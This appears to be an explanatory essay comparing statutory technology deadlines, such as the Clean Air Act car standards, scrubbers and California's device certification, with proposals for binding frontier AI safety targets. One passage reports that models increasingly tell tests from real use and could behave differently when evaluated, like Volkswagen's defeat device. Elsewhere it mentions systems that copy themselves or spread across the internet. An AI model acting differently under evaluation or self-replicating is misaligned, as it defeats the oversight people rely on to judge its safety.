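# What statutory technology deadlines reveal about setting binding AI capability or safety targets

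## What a statutory technology deadline is

A statutory technology deadline is a date in a law by which a technology must exist or meet a standard, or by which someone must install it or take it off the market. Legislatures have set such dates for cleaner cars, fusion plants and cargo scanners. The most famous are probably those in the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90 percent within a few years. The Act became a model for later environmental laws in the United States and elsewhere, as Schmalensee and Stavins note in *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act* (2018).

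Lawmakers now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. People who want binding rules for the most capable AI systems disagree about timing. Some would fix calendar dates, and others would let each duty wait until technical standards exist. A third group prefers a trigger, an event that starts the duty whenever it happens, such as a model reaching a certain level of ability. A fourth would ban the most capable systems until their developers show that they are safe. Half a century of laws with deadlines is relevant to this debate, but the word "deadline" covers several different things, and their results have differed.

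### Four kinds of date

An agency deadline orders a public body to act, usually by issuing a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) gives a typical case: after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Congress gave the Coast Guard one year to issue standards for devices that monitor tank levels and pressure. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) treats such deadlines as a way for politicians to control agencies, much like appointments and budgets. Presidents and courts also set deadlines for agencies (Mastrodimos, 2023), but those are not statutory. An agency deadline does not itself produce technology, but firms often cannot comply with a requirement until an agency has written the details, so a late rule can delay every step that follows.

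A date attached to a performance standard binds firms directly. The law demands a result, such as a limit on grams of pollutant per mile, and leaves the method to the firm. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, describes such a standard as a criterion plus a test protocol. Johnson writes that in the early 1970s European and Japanese engineers expected their governments to require catalytic devices in exhaust systems, while American engineers knew that their regulator cared about the test result, not the device. A law is technology-forcing when no existing technology can meet its standard, because firms then have to invent one that can. The opposite approach, technology-following, requires a technology only after someone has shown that it works.

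An arrival goal is looser. It sets a date by which a technology should exist, or a quantity that industry should produce, often with no penalty for missing it. The yearly US targets for renewable fuel are close to this type. *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* (Carlson and Burtraw, 2019) counts the attempt to produce low-carbon fuels among the Act's greatest failures, and mentions that the government sometimes announced a year's target after the year had ended.

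The last kind is a withdrawal date, by which a product must leave the market. Lead in gasoline is the standard example, although Congress at first gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the Act, only the power to prohibit fuel additives. The EPA began the phase-down in 1974. Withdrawal requires less invention than the other kinds because stopping sales takes no new technology, but the product still needs a substitute.

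Real statutes mix these. Lead ruins exhaust catalysts, so carmakers could not use them to meet their performance standard until oil companies sold unleaded fuel. The 1986 law on cleaning up toxic waste sites went much further. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, it set deadlines for the EPA, 19 other federal agencies, every state, thousands of local groups and over a million business facilities.

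### The parts of a working deadline

A binding deadline has a measure, a date, a penalty, a rule about who can go to court, and usually a provision for relief. Section 202(b) of the 1970 Act contains the measure, the date and the relief provision. The penalty and the rule about who can go to court are in other sections of the Act.

The measure defines what counts as compliance. For carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel), the U.S. Congress required "a reduction of at least 90 per centum" from what the rules allowed a 1970 car to emit. For nitrogen oxides, the baseline was the average emissions the EPA would measure from 1971 cars not yet subject to any nitrogen oxides limit. Congress therefore set the percentage before anyone knew what the nitrogen oxides limit would be in grams.

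The date was model year 1975 for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and 1976 for nitrogen oxides. A model year is the annual production period that includes January 1 of the year in question, and the EPA could redefine it to stop a manufacturer from building cars early to escape the new standard. Congress also gave the EPA its own deadline of 180 days to issue the standards.

Section 203 prohibited selling a new car without a certificate showing that it met the standards. Section 205 set a fine of up to $10,000 for each car sold in violation, so a company that sold 100,000 uncertified cars could have been fined up to $1 billion.

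An escape valve is a clause that lets an authority suspend, waive or lower a requirement under stated conditions. From January 1972 any manufacturer could ask for the 1975 standards to start a year later, and the EPA had 60 days to answer. It could agree only if all of these held:

- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the company had made every good-faith effort to comply;
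- the company had proved that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
- a feasibility study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with other information, had not indicated otherwise.

A company that won a suspension still had to meet an interim standard, set at the best control that available technology could achieve with cost taken into account, and the suspension could last no more than one year. The exception was narrow, since the company also bore the burden of proof and an outside scientific body's findings could defeat its application.

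Under section 304, any person could, after giving 60 days' notice, sue a violator of an emission standard or sue the head of the EPA for neglecting a compulsory duty. Under section 307, a company could challenge a decision on suspension, but only in the federal appeals court in Washington and normally within 30 days. The list of decisions open to challenge in that court omits the 90 percent standards themselves. Yeatman (2014) traces the pairing of deadlines with citizen suits to a theory popular in 1970 that industries come to dominate the agencies that regulate them. If Congress distrusted the EPA's future leaders, it made sense to let outsiders sue to enforce the deadlines.

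If someone sues an agency for missing a statutory deadline, a judge can order the agency to act but cannot dictate the content of the rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts weigh the circumstances before ordering the agency to act at all. Congress has sometimes added a "hammer", a consequence that takes effect automatically if the agency is late. Under a 1984 hazardous waste law, certain disposal methods would become illegal if the EPA did not regulate them in time, so a missed agency deadline would become a withdrawal date for industry.

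### What can happen to a deadline

The outcomes below apply to every kind of date and are measured against the original date, so a duty fulfilled on a postponed schedule does not count as "met on time".

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Met on time | Those under the duty did all that the law originally required by the original date. |
| Met late | They did all of it, but after the date, and nobody had changed the law. |
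| Date moved | The legislature, or an agency with the power to do so, substituted a later date. |
| Requirement lowered | Someone with authority reduced what was due, whether or not the date changed. |
| Waived repeatedly | The text stayed the same while officials used an escape valve again and again. |
| Repealed | The legislature removed the duty. |
| Left in the law but ignored | The duty is still on the books, and nobody complies with it, enforces it or amends it. |

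Several of these can apply to one deadline. REAL ID, a 2005 law on the identity documents that US federal agencies may accept, is a simple case of a moved date. By 2024, its enforcement had slipped to May 2025, 17 years after the first compliance deadline (Sylvester, 2024, *Compelling Compliance*). In the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress changed both the requirement and the date by adjusting the car standards and extending the deadlines for clean air (Congressional Research Service, 2020). AI law already has an example. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the European Union's recent changes to its AI Act for only giving Brussels more time.

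In the table, "missed" means only that the requirement was not met by the deadline. The table deliberately omits "failed" as an outcome, because judging whether a law achieved its purpose requires a comparison with what would have happened under a different deadline or none.

The people who wrote and studied the 1970 Act did not always keep the two apart. *Clean Air Act Amendments* records that Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the Act, named deadlines as one of its three fundamental principles and later said that success or failure would be measured against those principles. The Act soon fell short by that measure, since the country's air was supposed to be clean by May 31, 1977, and most cities were still in violation that summer. Downing and Brady's study of smog in Los Angeles, *Implementing the Clean Air Act*, concluded that the Act had failed to achieve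 its goal. Congress replaced the 1977 date with new deadlines of 1982 and 1987, and Reed wrote about the lull between them in *Marking Time* in 1985.

Over a longer period, however, Carlson and Burtraw report that average levels of carbon monoxide in US air have fallen by 86 percent, sulfur dioxide by 84 percent and lead by 99 percent. Ozone, the main ingredient of the smog that Downing and Brady studied, is down only 32 percent, so their pessimism had some basis. The deadlines should not be credited with all of these declines, because the Act also contained permits, fuel rules and special powers for California, and the totals do not separate their effects.

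Comparing rules with and without deadlines gives better evidence of the deadlines' effect. Several studies that the Congressional Research Service reviewed found that agencies miss statutory deadlines much more often than they meet them. Yet, other things equal, agencies finish a few months sooner with a deadline than without one. A deadline can therefore help even when an agency misses it, but the delay can still cause harm. GAO warned that one overdue change to the toxic-waste program could needlessly prolong people's exposure to hazardous substances.

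A deadline can also fail to achieve its purpose even when it is met. Johnson describes how Volkswagen sold diesel cars that complied on paper because their software ran the nitrogen oxide controls fully only under the precise conditions of the official test. Hammers carry a milder version of the same risk, since an agency trying to avoid one may rush out a rule and neglect its other work.

### What a binding AI target could be

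Almost every proposal uses the term "frontier model", which means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of a frontier model, with some people judging a model by its ability relative to today's best models, others also requiring a capacity for severe harm, and some governments going by the amount of computation used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the best on general tests, so the boundary moves whenever the best models improve.

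An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, warns of an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be afterwards. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. This is worrying because they could behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

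Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Compute appeals to regulators because they can count it, but *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cautions that it measures an input, not capability itself.

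A binding target could require reaching a capability, demonstrating a safety property, or having a safeguard in place. The first resembles an arrival goal. Most proposals for AI law aim to slow developers down, but there is reason to limit the delay if a rival might overtake them. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a rule under which no capability milestone may arrive more than a set number of months later than it would have at full speed.

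A safety property is closer to a performance standard. Gan's example comes from the AI Futures Project, which has proposed capping the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for instance at 1 percent a month. A constant hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. To enforce such a cap, third-party assessors would have to estimate the hazard itself, and no test protocol for that exists comparable to the one for car exhaust.

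Safeguards are easier to check. If a law reserved a minimum share of a company's compute for safety research (25 percent in one of the AI Futures Project's examples), inspectors would need to know how the company uses its compute and whether it publishes the research. California's SB 53 relies on company documents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies get powers to verify what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But a company can have every required safeguard in place and still have an unsafe model.

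Combining a safety property with a date is difficult, as Gan shows with an illustrative calculation. Suppose that the most advanced model in the scenario would, without protection, carry 57 times the permitted monthly hazard. Safety research must then halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If a company put all its compute into that research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. Suppose also that development would take 18 months at full speed and may finish at most 12 months late, so the company has 30 months. The safety requirement and the deadline then appear compatible. But if safety research were half as productive as assumed, the halvings alone would take more than 34 months, and the company could not meet both targets however it divided its compute. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these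 terms.

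## The case for fixed dates

Gan's calculation takes the productivity of safety research as given. People who favor fixed dates think law can raise it. Their economic argument for technology-forcing is that safety technology is scarce mainly because nobody has to buy it, and that a hard standard with a date creates buyers.

The argument begins with harm that falls on people other than those who profit from causing it. A power company that burns high-sulfur coal saves money while people downwind breathe the smoke. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) says that industry tends to underinvest in research in general, and that the incentive is even weaker for pollution controls because clean air is a public good. A scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust, produces almost nothing the plant can sell, so there is a market for scrubbers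 only if government creates one. AI differs somewhat because customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, which makes some kinds of safety profitable. But developers have much less reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make.

Competition makes this worse. An AI company might be willing to spend six more months on testing if its rivals did the same, but if it acts alone, it loses six months of sales and perhaps its lead. A common date would bind all of them at once, so none would fall behind by complying. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September 2026 of a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the heads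 of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown in AI development the same month. Each of them could slow down without a law, so presumably they want their rivals to slow down too. But the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go full speed, and a national deadline would not bind foreign competitors.

With a fixed date, suppliers also know when they can expect customers. Someone developing a scrubber, or a better test for dangerous AI capabilities, has to spend money years before selling anything. If regulators promise only to act once the technology is ready, the developer has little to show investors, and the technology may never be ready if nobody pays for its development. A firm date set years ahead leaves time for the work and makes it worth funding. Firms that expect the rule are therefore likely to start investing before it takes effect.

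Ceres' *EPA’s Effective Track Record Forecasting Technological Progress* (2024) makes a similar argument from four sets of EPA rules, including the car standards of the 1970s. Industry said the technology was unready or unaffordable, and Ceres concludes that the EPA's forecasts were better. Ceres is a nonprofit that promotes such policies, and we can't tell from four cases how often regulators forecast correctly. Still, firms sometimes met a deadline with a solution that nobody had predicted, which is a good argument for performance standards.

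### The evidence from sulfur dioxide

Taylor and colleagues test the claims about suppliers and expectations. London power stations removed sulfur dioxide from their exhaust as early as 1926. In 1971 only three commercial scrubbers were running at US power plants, although the federal government had been funding research since 1955.

To measure invention, the researchers built two collections of US patents. For the first, they asked the patent examiner responsible for the field which classes to search, and found 2,681 relevant patents from 1887 to 1997. For the second, they searched titles and abstracts by keyword and discarded the irrelevant results, which left 1,237 patents granted between 1975 and 1996.

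Before 1970, inventors filed at most four relevant patents a year. After Congress provided for national air-quality standards in 1970, the number never fell below 76. Earlier federal laws had left most decisions to the states and so had not created a national market.

Taylor and colleagues also compared regulation with public research spending. Their regression used a variable that was on when inventors were likely to be responding strongly to a law or the prospect of one, and off otherwise. In the larger collection, this variable explained 39 percent of the variation in patenting, while public research spending explained 4 percent. In the smaller collection, regulation explained 64 percent, and spending again explained almost nothing.

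The gap is large, but the method somewhat favors regulation. The researchers set the start and end dates of the regulation variable by judging when inventors were responding, so it could fit the data more easily than a fixed series of budgets. Private firms own most of the patents, so patents are also a poor measure of what public laboratories contribute. The study describes a set of EPA-funded prototypes as key to the scrubbers now used worldwide. The jump around 1970 is more persuasive than either regression, although public research funding had also risen sharply in 1968.

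Suppliers responded much as proponents of fixed dates would expect. The number of US scrubber vendors grew from one to sixteen during the 1970s, and the capital cost of a standard system halved over about twenty years. Much of the improvement came from running scrubbers in customers' plants, which gave suppliers experience they could not have gained in a laboratory alone. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Each time the total amount of electricity generated by plants with scrubbers doubled, the cost of running the equipment fell by 17 percent.

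The evidence on expectations is more awkward for supporters of fixed dates. In 1987 the Senate failed to pass a law that many people expected to require cheap, moderately effective scrubbers at every power plant. Patenting peaked in 1988, and the experts the researchers interviewed attributed the peak to the expected law. When Congress did act, in 1990, it let plants trade emission allowances, and many utilities switched to low-sulfur coal instead. So inventors do respond to a rule before it exists, but those who bet on this one never got the large market for cheap scrubbers they expected. Taylor and colleagues consider a policy of "deliberate uncertainty", in which government encourages invention by threatening rules that it may not adopt, and doubt that it could work for long before someone challenged the threats.

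They also reject what they call "RD&D and wait", in which government funds research, development and demonstration but requires nothing until the technology is mature. Improvements would then come late or from abroad. They prefer to combine research funding with a strict performance standard that regulators revisit perhaps every five years and tighten as technology improves.

This evidence supports hard standards more clearly than it supports deadlines. The study does not compare early deadlines with late ones, or having a deadline with having none. It lists a tight deadline for clean air as one of three incentives in the 1970s, along with the strictness of the rule for new plants and the scarcity of low-sulfur coal, and does not separate their effects. The first rule for new plants also did not require a new invention, because the EPA had to base it on adequately demonstrated technology.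 AI developers may face a harder task, because nobody has yet built even a crude equivalent of the 1926 scrubber for proving that a frontier model is safe.

Research on other industries is mixed. Taylor and colleagues cite work by Jaffe and Palmer that found no correlation between spending on pollution control and patenting, and work by Lanjouw and Mody that found the two moved together with a lag of about two years. They distrust both findings because broad patent data hide differences between technologies.

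### Why a weak standard can be worse than none

How useful a fixed date is depends on the standard attached to it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to show how a low standard can make AI less safe.

The model has a developer, who builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, who adapts it for a particular use such as medicine. The developer brings the system's safety from zero to a level β₀. The specialist can then raise it to β₁. In the simplest version the developer pays β₀², the specialist pays (β₁ − β₀)², and customers pay β₁ for the finished product. Costs rise with the square of the effort, so each extra step is more expensive than the last. Laufer and colleagues let the two firms bargain over the revenue, but an equal split keeps the arithmetic short:

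| Rule | Safety after developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.5. Now suppose that a regulator requires a final level of 0.49 and makes the specialist alone responsible for meeting it. The developer stops investing in safety because it knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall. The specialist does all the work, barely breaks even, and stops at 0.49, so the rule lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any division of revenue in which neither firm takes all of it, some floor below the unregulated level has this effect. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot lower safety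 in this way.

In the last row, strict rules on both firms double the level of safety and raise both firms' profits. The firms could not achieve this just by promising it to each other. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1. The developer would foresee this and invest less. The rule works as a commitment device because it makes each firm's promise believable to the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

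The model leaves out much of what makes AI policy difficult. The regulator can measure safety as a single number, and penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the rule. Customers pay for all the safety they get, so the model omits harm to third parties. The two firms are partners in a supply chain, not rivals racing to release an AI model. The model also has no dates. For someone drafting a dated law, it is mostly a warning against accepting a weak standard in exchange for an early date, or exempting the developers of general-purpose models. Someone who prefers triggers or a ban could cite it just as well.

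### AI proposals that carry a date

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on international prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organizations have signed the call, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

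The organizers envision a binding treaty under which governments would license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations, while an international body checked compliance. The campaign gives examples of red lines, including giving AI control over nuclear launches and building systems that can copy themselves without permission, but does not endorse a particular list. It chose 2026 because it expects the opportunity for effective action to shrink, and it cites a forecast with a median date of 2027 for AI systems that can spread across the internet on their own.

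The organizers' plan was more modest than their headline. By the end of 2026, they hoped for a General Assembly resolution inviting treaty negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments launching them. They also hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, would define the red lines, but GDN Online reported that the meeting did not aim to produce a treaty. The campaign has held six workshops and involved diplomats from more than twenty countries, but as of early December 2026, governments still have no such agreement.

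At an AI safety summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, Guterres set a later date by asking UN member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models among the framework's intended contents. Guterres did not specify whether the framework should be legally binding. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, supports regulation and that participants wanted an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. Competition between the United States and China is the obvious obstacle. The Express Tribune describes international regulation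 as little more than a pipe dream while the two countries compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press for the deadline.

The oldest of these dates comes from 2023, when Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The treaty would bind the states that joined it, and Guterres wants it to ban weapons that select and kill people without human control. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on November 24, 2026 he was still asking the Security Council to have negotiations launched urgently, so states will almost certainly miss the date.

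None of the three is a statutory deadline. Under each, governments are supposed to make rules, much as under an agency deadline, but no court can order a government to comply. Their poor progress is evidence about diplomacy, not about whether AI companies would meet a hard standard set by law.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron promoted in November 2026, has no deadlines or common risk limits. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories by November 23, allAfrica reports. The Call was probably easier to sign without a date, but there is also no day on which anyone can say that a signatory has failed. Macron wants to make agreement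 to its principles a condition for market access, which would give the Call some force even without a date.

Firmer rules have some political support. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. But the technology-forcing argument requires a numerical limit with a date, such as "from January 2029, no frontier model may exceed this failure rate on this test", and none of these international proposals contains such a number.

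Mandatory spending is easier to quantify. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, calls on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The AI Futures Project gives a similar example of 25 percent of computing power. A legislature could already attach a date to either share. But a company could spend the full amount on research that achieves little, and the sulfur dioxide record gives some reason to doubt that money without a required result will produce much usable technology.

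## The case for waiting until standards exist

Legislators would have to know which test to trust, what failure rate developers could reach, and how long that would take before they could put a numerical safety limit and a date into an AI law. People who prefer to wait doubt that legislators can know these things in advance. They would impose a legal duty only after someone has shown a method that works and experts have agreed on how to test the result. Until then, government could fund research and demand information, but it would not punish a company for failing at something nobody knows how to do.

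*Deadlines In Administrative Law* notes that Congress delegates technical decisions because agencies have better information and more expertise. It is a little odd, then, for Congress to decide how long those decisions should take. In *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, Wu (2025) gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, which ordered agencies to issue more than 400 rules within a year. By May 2023, almost thirteen years after the act passed, they had written 224, and not all of those were final. Critics blamed the agencies, while the agencies and some legislators said the deadlines had been too short. Setting a deadline for new technology takes even more foresight, because regulators usually know less than the engineers who would have to build it.

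A date in a statute also stays the same when circumstances change. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process an application for a nuclear waste facility at Yucca Mountain, then repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012, Mastrodimos writes, the Department of Energy had about $25 million left for its side of the process, which would last less than two months at the $14 million a month it needed. The problem there was money, but a technical surprise would leave a legislature in the same position. It can amend the law, but that takes time and gives everyone a chance to renegotiate the law's other terms.

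Firms may also learn from impossible deadlines to expect relief. Suppose ten companies face a standard that none of them can meet today. A company that expects an extension can save money by doing very little. If most of them do the same, the technology will not exist when the deadline arrives, and the government will have to grant the extension or shut down the industry. A company that made a serious effort will then have higher costs than its rivals and no advantage over them, so fewer companies will try next time. The federal government postponed the 1970 Act's car standards three times, which probably encouraged companies to think this way. A duty that begins only after somebody has met the standard is more believable, because nobody can plausibly call the standard impossible.

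The last worry is that a premature standard could lock in a poor technology. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives as an example of a very specific rule a requirement that developers fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model toward answers people rate highly. If a legislature had enacted that rule in 2024, developers would have had to keep using the method even after finding a better one. A performance standard avoids this problem by letting developers choose the method, but it still fixes the test, and if the test is poor, companies will spend their effort on passing it.

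### The Administrative Conference and Abbott

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that recommends improvements in how agencies work. Its 1978 recommendation *Time Limits on Agency Actions*, which Wu quotes, reported a "substantial degree of noncompliance" with every statutory time limit studied. In 1993 ACUS advised Congress that it generally should not legislate time limits on rulemaking. Citing its 1978 work, it argued that unrealistic limits produce either hasty rules or missed deadlines that undermine respect for the process. It accepted that Congress had the right to set deadlines but objected that they were impractical.

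If Congress set a deadline anyway, ACUS wanted it to give the agency enough resources to meet the date without neglecting other work. ACUS particularly disliked hammers that put an agency's proposed rule into force automatically, since a policy could then become law without any public discussion. Congress had included one in a 1990 food labeling law. According to Wu, if the Food and Drug Administration did not issue final rules within 24 months, its proposed rules would become binding.

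Alden Abbott's *The Case Against Federal Statutory and Judicial Deadlines* (1987) is a cost-benefit appraisal of the same practice. Abbott discussed deadlines that agencies could not meet and observed that courts do not enforce time limits blindly. In a 1974 case that Wu cites, a federal appeals court said judges could allow more time if compliance was technologically impossible or would unduly jeopardize other essential programs. If judges excuse impossible deadlines, setting them achieves little except litigation. Abbott's alternatives included having agencies set their own deadlines or announce goals, and having Congress set nonbinding dates. According to Mastrodimos, both Abbott and Edward Tomlinson, who wrote a report for the Administrative Conference in 1978, thought that making agencies set their own deadlines would be more economical, though Tomlinson admitted that nobody had yet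 tested the idea.

These alternatives also have problems. The Administrative Conference would have relied on courts to order action after unreasonable delay, but Wu explains that such cases are hard to win without a statutory date. Judges weigh the length of the delay against factors such as the agency's other priorities, and they tend to defer to the agency. Abbott believed that courts would not enforce deadlines that agencies set for themselves, but Mastrodimos finds that most courts that have considered the question since then have enforced them. Agencies sometimes miss those deadlines too. So letting the better-informed party choose the date does not guarantee a realistic one, and the date may be less flexible than Abbott hoped.

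Both arguments also concern agency deadlines, so they support waiting in AI law only indirectly. If an agency can't reliably produce a test on schedule, it makes little sense for a company's duty to pass that test to begin on a fixed date. But an agency may be late only because it has too few staff, and that kind of delay isn't evidence about whether the technology is feasible.

According to Wu, penalties for lateness work best when Congress suspects that an agency is shirking, and worse when the agency lacks the resources to do what Congress wants. The same distinction applies to companies. A rigid date may punish companies that can't meet a standard because of the limits of engineering, while waiting rewards companies that could meet it but would rather not. A legislature usually can't tell which kind it is dealing with.

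### Technology-following in California

California faced this problem in the 1960s. The state created its Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board in 1960, and the board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961) covers its first six months, including its work on criteria for control devices and the testing of exhaust controls. The state followed technology instead of forcing it. It set an emissions limit in advance, but new cars did not have to meet it until the board had certified at least two devices that could do so at a reasonable cost.

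Miller and Solomon (2009) report in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* that regulators considered a device's durability as well as its cost, and how easily they could ensure that it kept working. They also considered the manufacturer's finances and whether it could supply enough devices to fit most cars. The state required two devices because it did not want to give the first successful inventor a monopoly.

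In March 1964 the major carmakers said they could not meet the new exhaust standard until 1967. Three months later the board certified four devices, all from independent manufacturers, which activated the requirement for the 1966 model year. In August the carmakers announced that they had developed engine modifications that were better than the independents' devices and would be ready in time.

In one respect, waiting worked. The state did not have to guess when the technology would be ready, and once outsiders had proved that it was, the carmakers found a solution within months. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* says that more than 1.5 million California cars had emission controls by 1967, a year before controls came to the rest of the country. The episode also gives some support to the worry about lock-in. If California had ordered carmakers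 to install one of the four certified devices, it would have imposed a technology that, by the carmakers' account, was already inferior two months later. It avoided this by requiring carmakers to meet an emission limit and letting them choose the method.

But the carmakers used none of the four devices. Many of the independent developers left the field, saying that California's process was too unreliable to justify their investment. Their work had triggered the requirement but earned them nothing, so the state could hardly expect outsiders to do such work again. The two-device rule had made their investment risky from the start, since even a developer with an excellent device could not count on a market until a competitor succeeded too.

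The carmakers had an incentive not to develop a working device, or at least not to admit that they had one, because no carmaker had to install anything until two devices had certificates. To take invented numbers, if a control added $50 to the cost of a car, a company that sold a million cars a year in the state would save $50 million for every year of delay.

The speed of the announcement in August 1964 made people wonder how long the companies had been holding back. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the industry's trade association and the four big American carmakers. It alleged that they had conspired since as early as 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying outsiders' patents for them. A settlement that October barred the companies from exchanging unpublished technical information about pollution controls and from filing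 joint statements with the agencies that set emission standards. The settlement did not prove the allegation, but the two-device rule gave each company a reason to keep quiet even without a conspiracy.

Miller and Solomon write that California shifted to technology-forcing because of this experience. The federal government had also been following technology, and in 1967 John Gardner, the secretary of health, education and welfare, told Congress that waiting had not worked very well. He thought the state of the art tended to "meander along" until regulation gave it a pull. Three years later Congress adopted the 90 percent standards. Miller and Solomon treat technology-following as an evolutionary dead end. However, they work for an association of northeastern state air agencies, and several states outside California had adopted its technology-forcing program.

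Some of the blame belongs to the two-device threshold, not to waiting as such. A provision in the 2005 California Code addresses monopoly differently. To get certain pollution controls certified, a maker can, as one option, accept whatever licensing agreements the state considers necessary for competition until a second device qualifies. With a rule like that in 1964, one approved device could have been enough to trigger the duty. But it would not have helped the independents much, because carmakers could still have used their own devices instead.

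### Principles first, rules later

People who argue for delaying precise, measurable AI requirements usually still want vaguer duties to bind companies immediately. Schuett and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments begin with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be "safe and secure". As practice matured, regulators would probably replace many of these with specific rules, such as requiring developers to follow a particular protocol when testing for dangerous capabilities. Some requirements could be specific rules from the start.

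Schuett and colleagues base this on several assumptions. Risks from frontier AI are changing quickly and are poorly understood, and many safety practices are still new. Developers are in the best position to improve those practices, while regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Under these conditions, a detailed rule may soon be out of date, or may encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, much as a restaurant inspector can recognize a dirty kitchen without being able to design a clean one. They say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

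Broad principles are harder to enforce than specific rules. A company accused of breaking a duty to be "safe and secure" can argue about what the words mean, and a regulator with few experts may lose that argument. The proposal therefore also calls for regulators and third parties to oversee companies closely, and for governments to urgently build regulatory capacity. Without these measures, it would come close to letting companies regulate themselves.

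Lawmakers have since done something similar. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, relies on companies' own risk practices and does not set a test that models must pass. In Europe, detailed rules were already law when the case for waiting was made. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until supporting standards were available, and the EU postponed those duties in 2026.

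### Who controls the pace

Critics reply that if duties begin only once standards exist, the companies bound by those duties control when they begin. Schuett and colleagues supply most of the premises for this objection. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and that regulators can't see much of what goes on inside the companies. Under a pure waiting rule, an AI company that perfects a reliable test for dangerous behavior would bring forward its own obligation to pass it. The company could delay that obligation without hiding anything, by putting its best researchers on other projects or finding reasonable objections to every draft standard.

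AI regulators may also get less help from outsiders than California did. In 1964 an independent inventor could buy a car and attach a device to it. An outside researcher can't do the equivalent with a frontier model unless the company provides access, and the company can withhold the most informative kinds of access. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, allow some of this work, but a method that works on them may not work on the most capable closed models.

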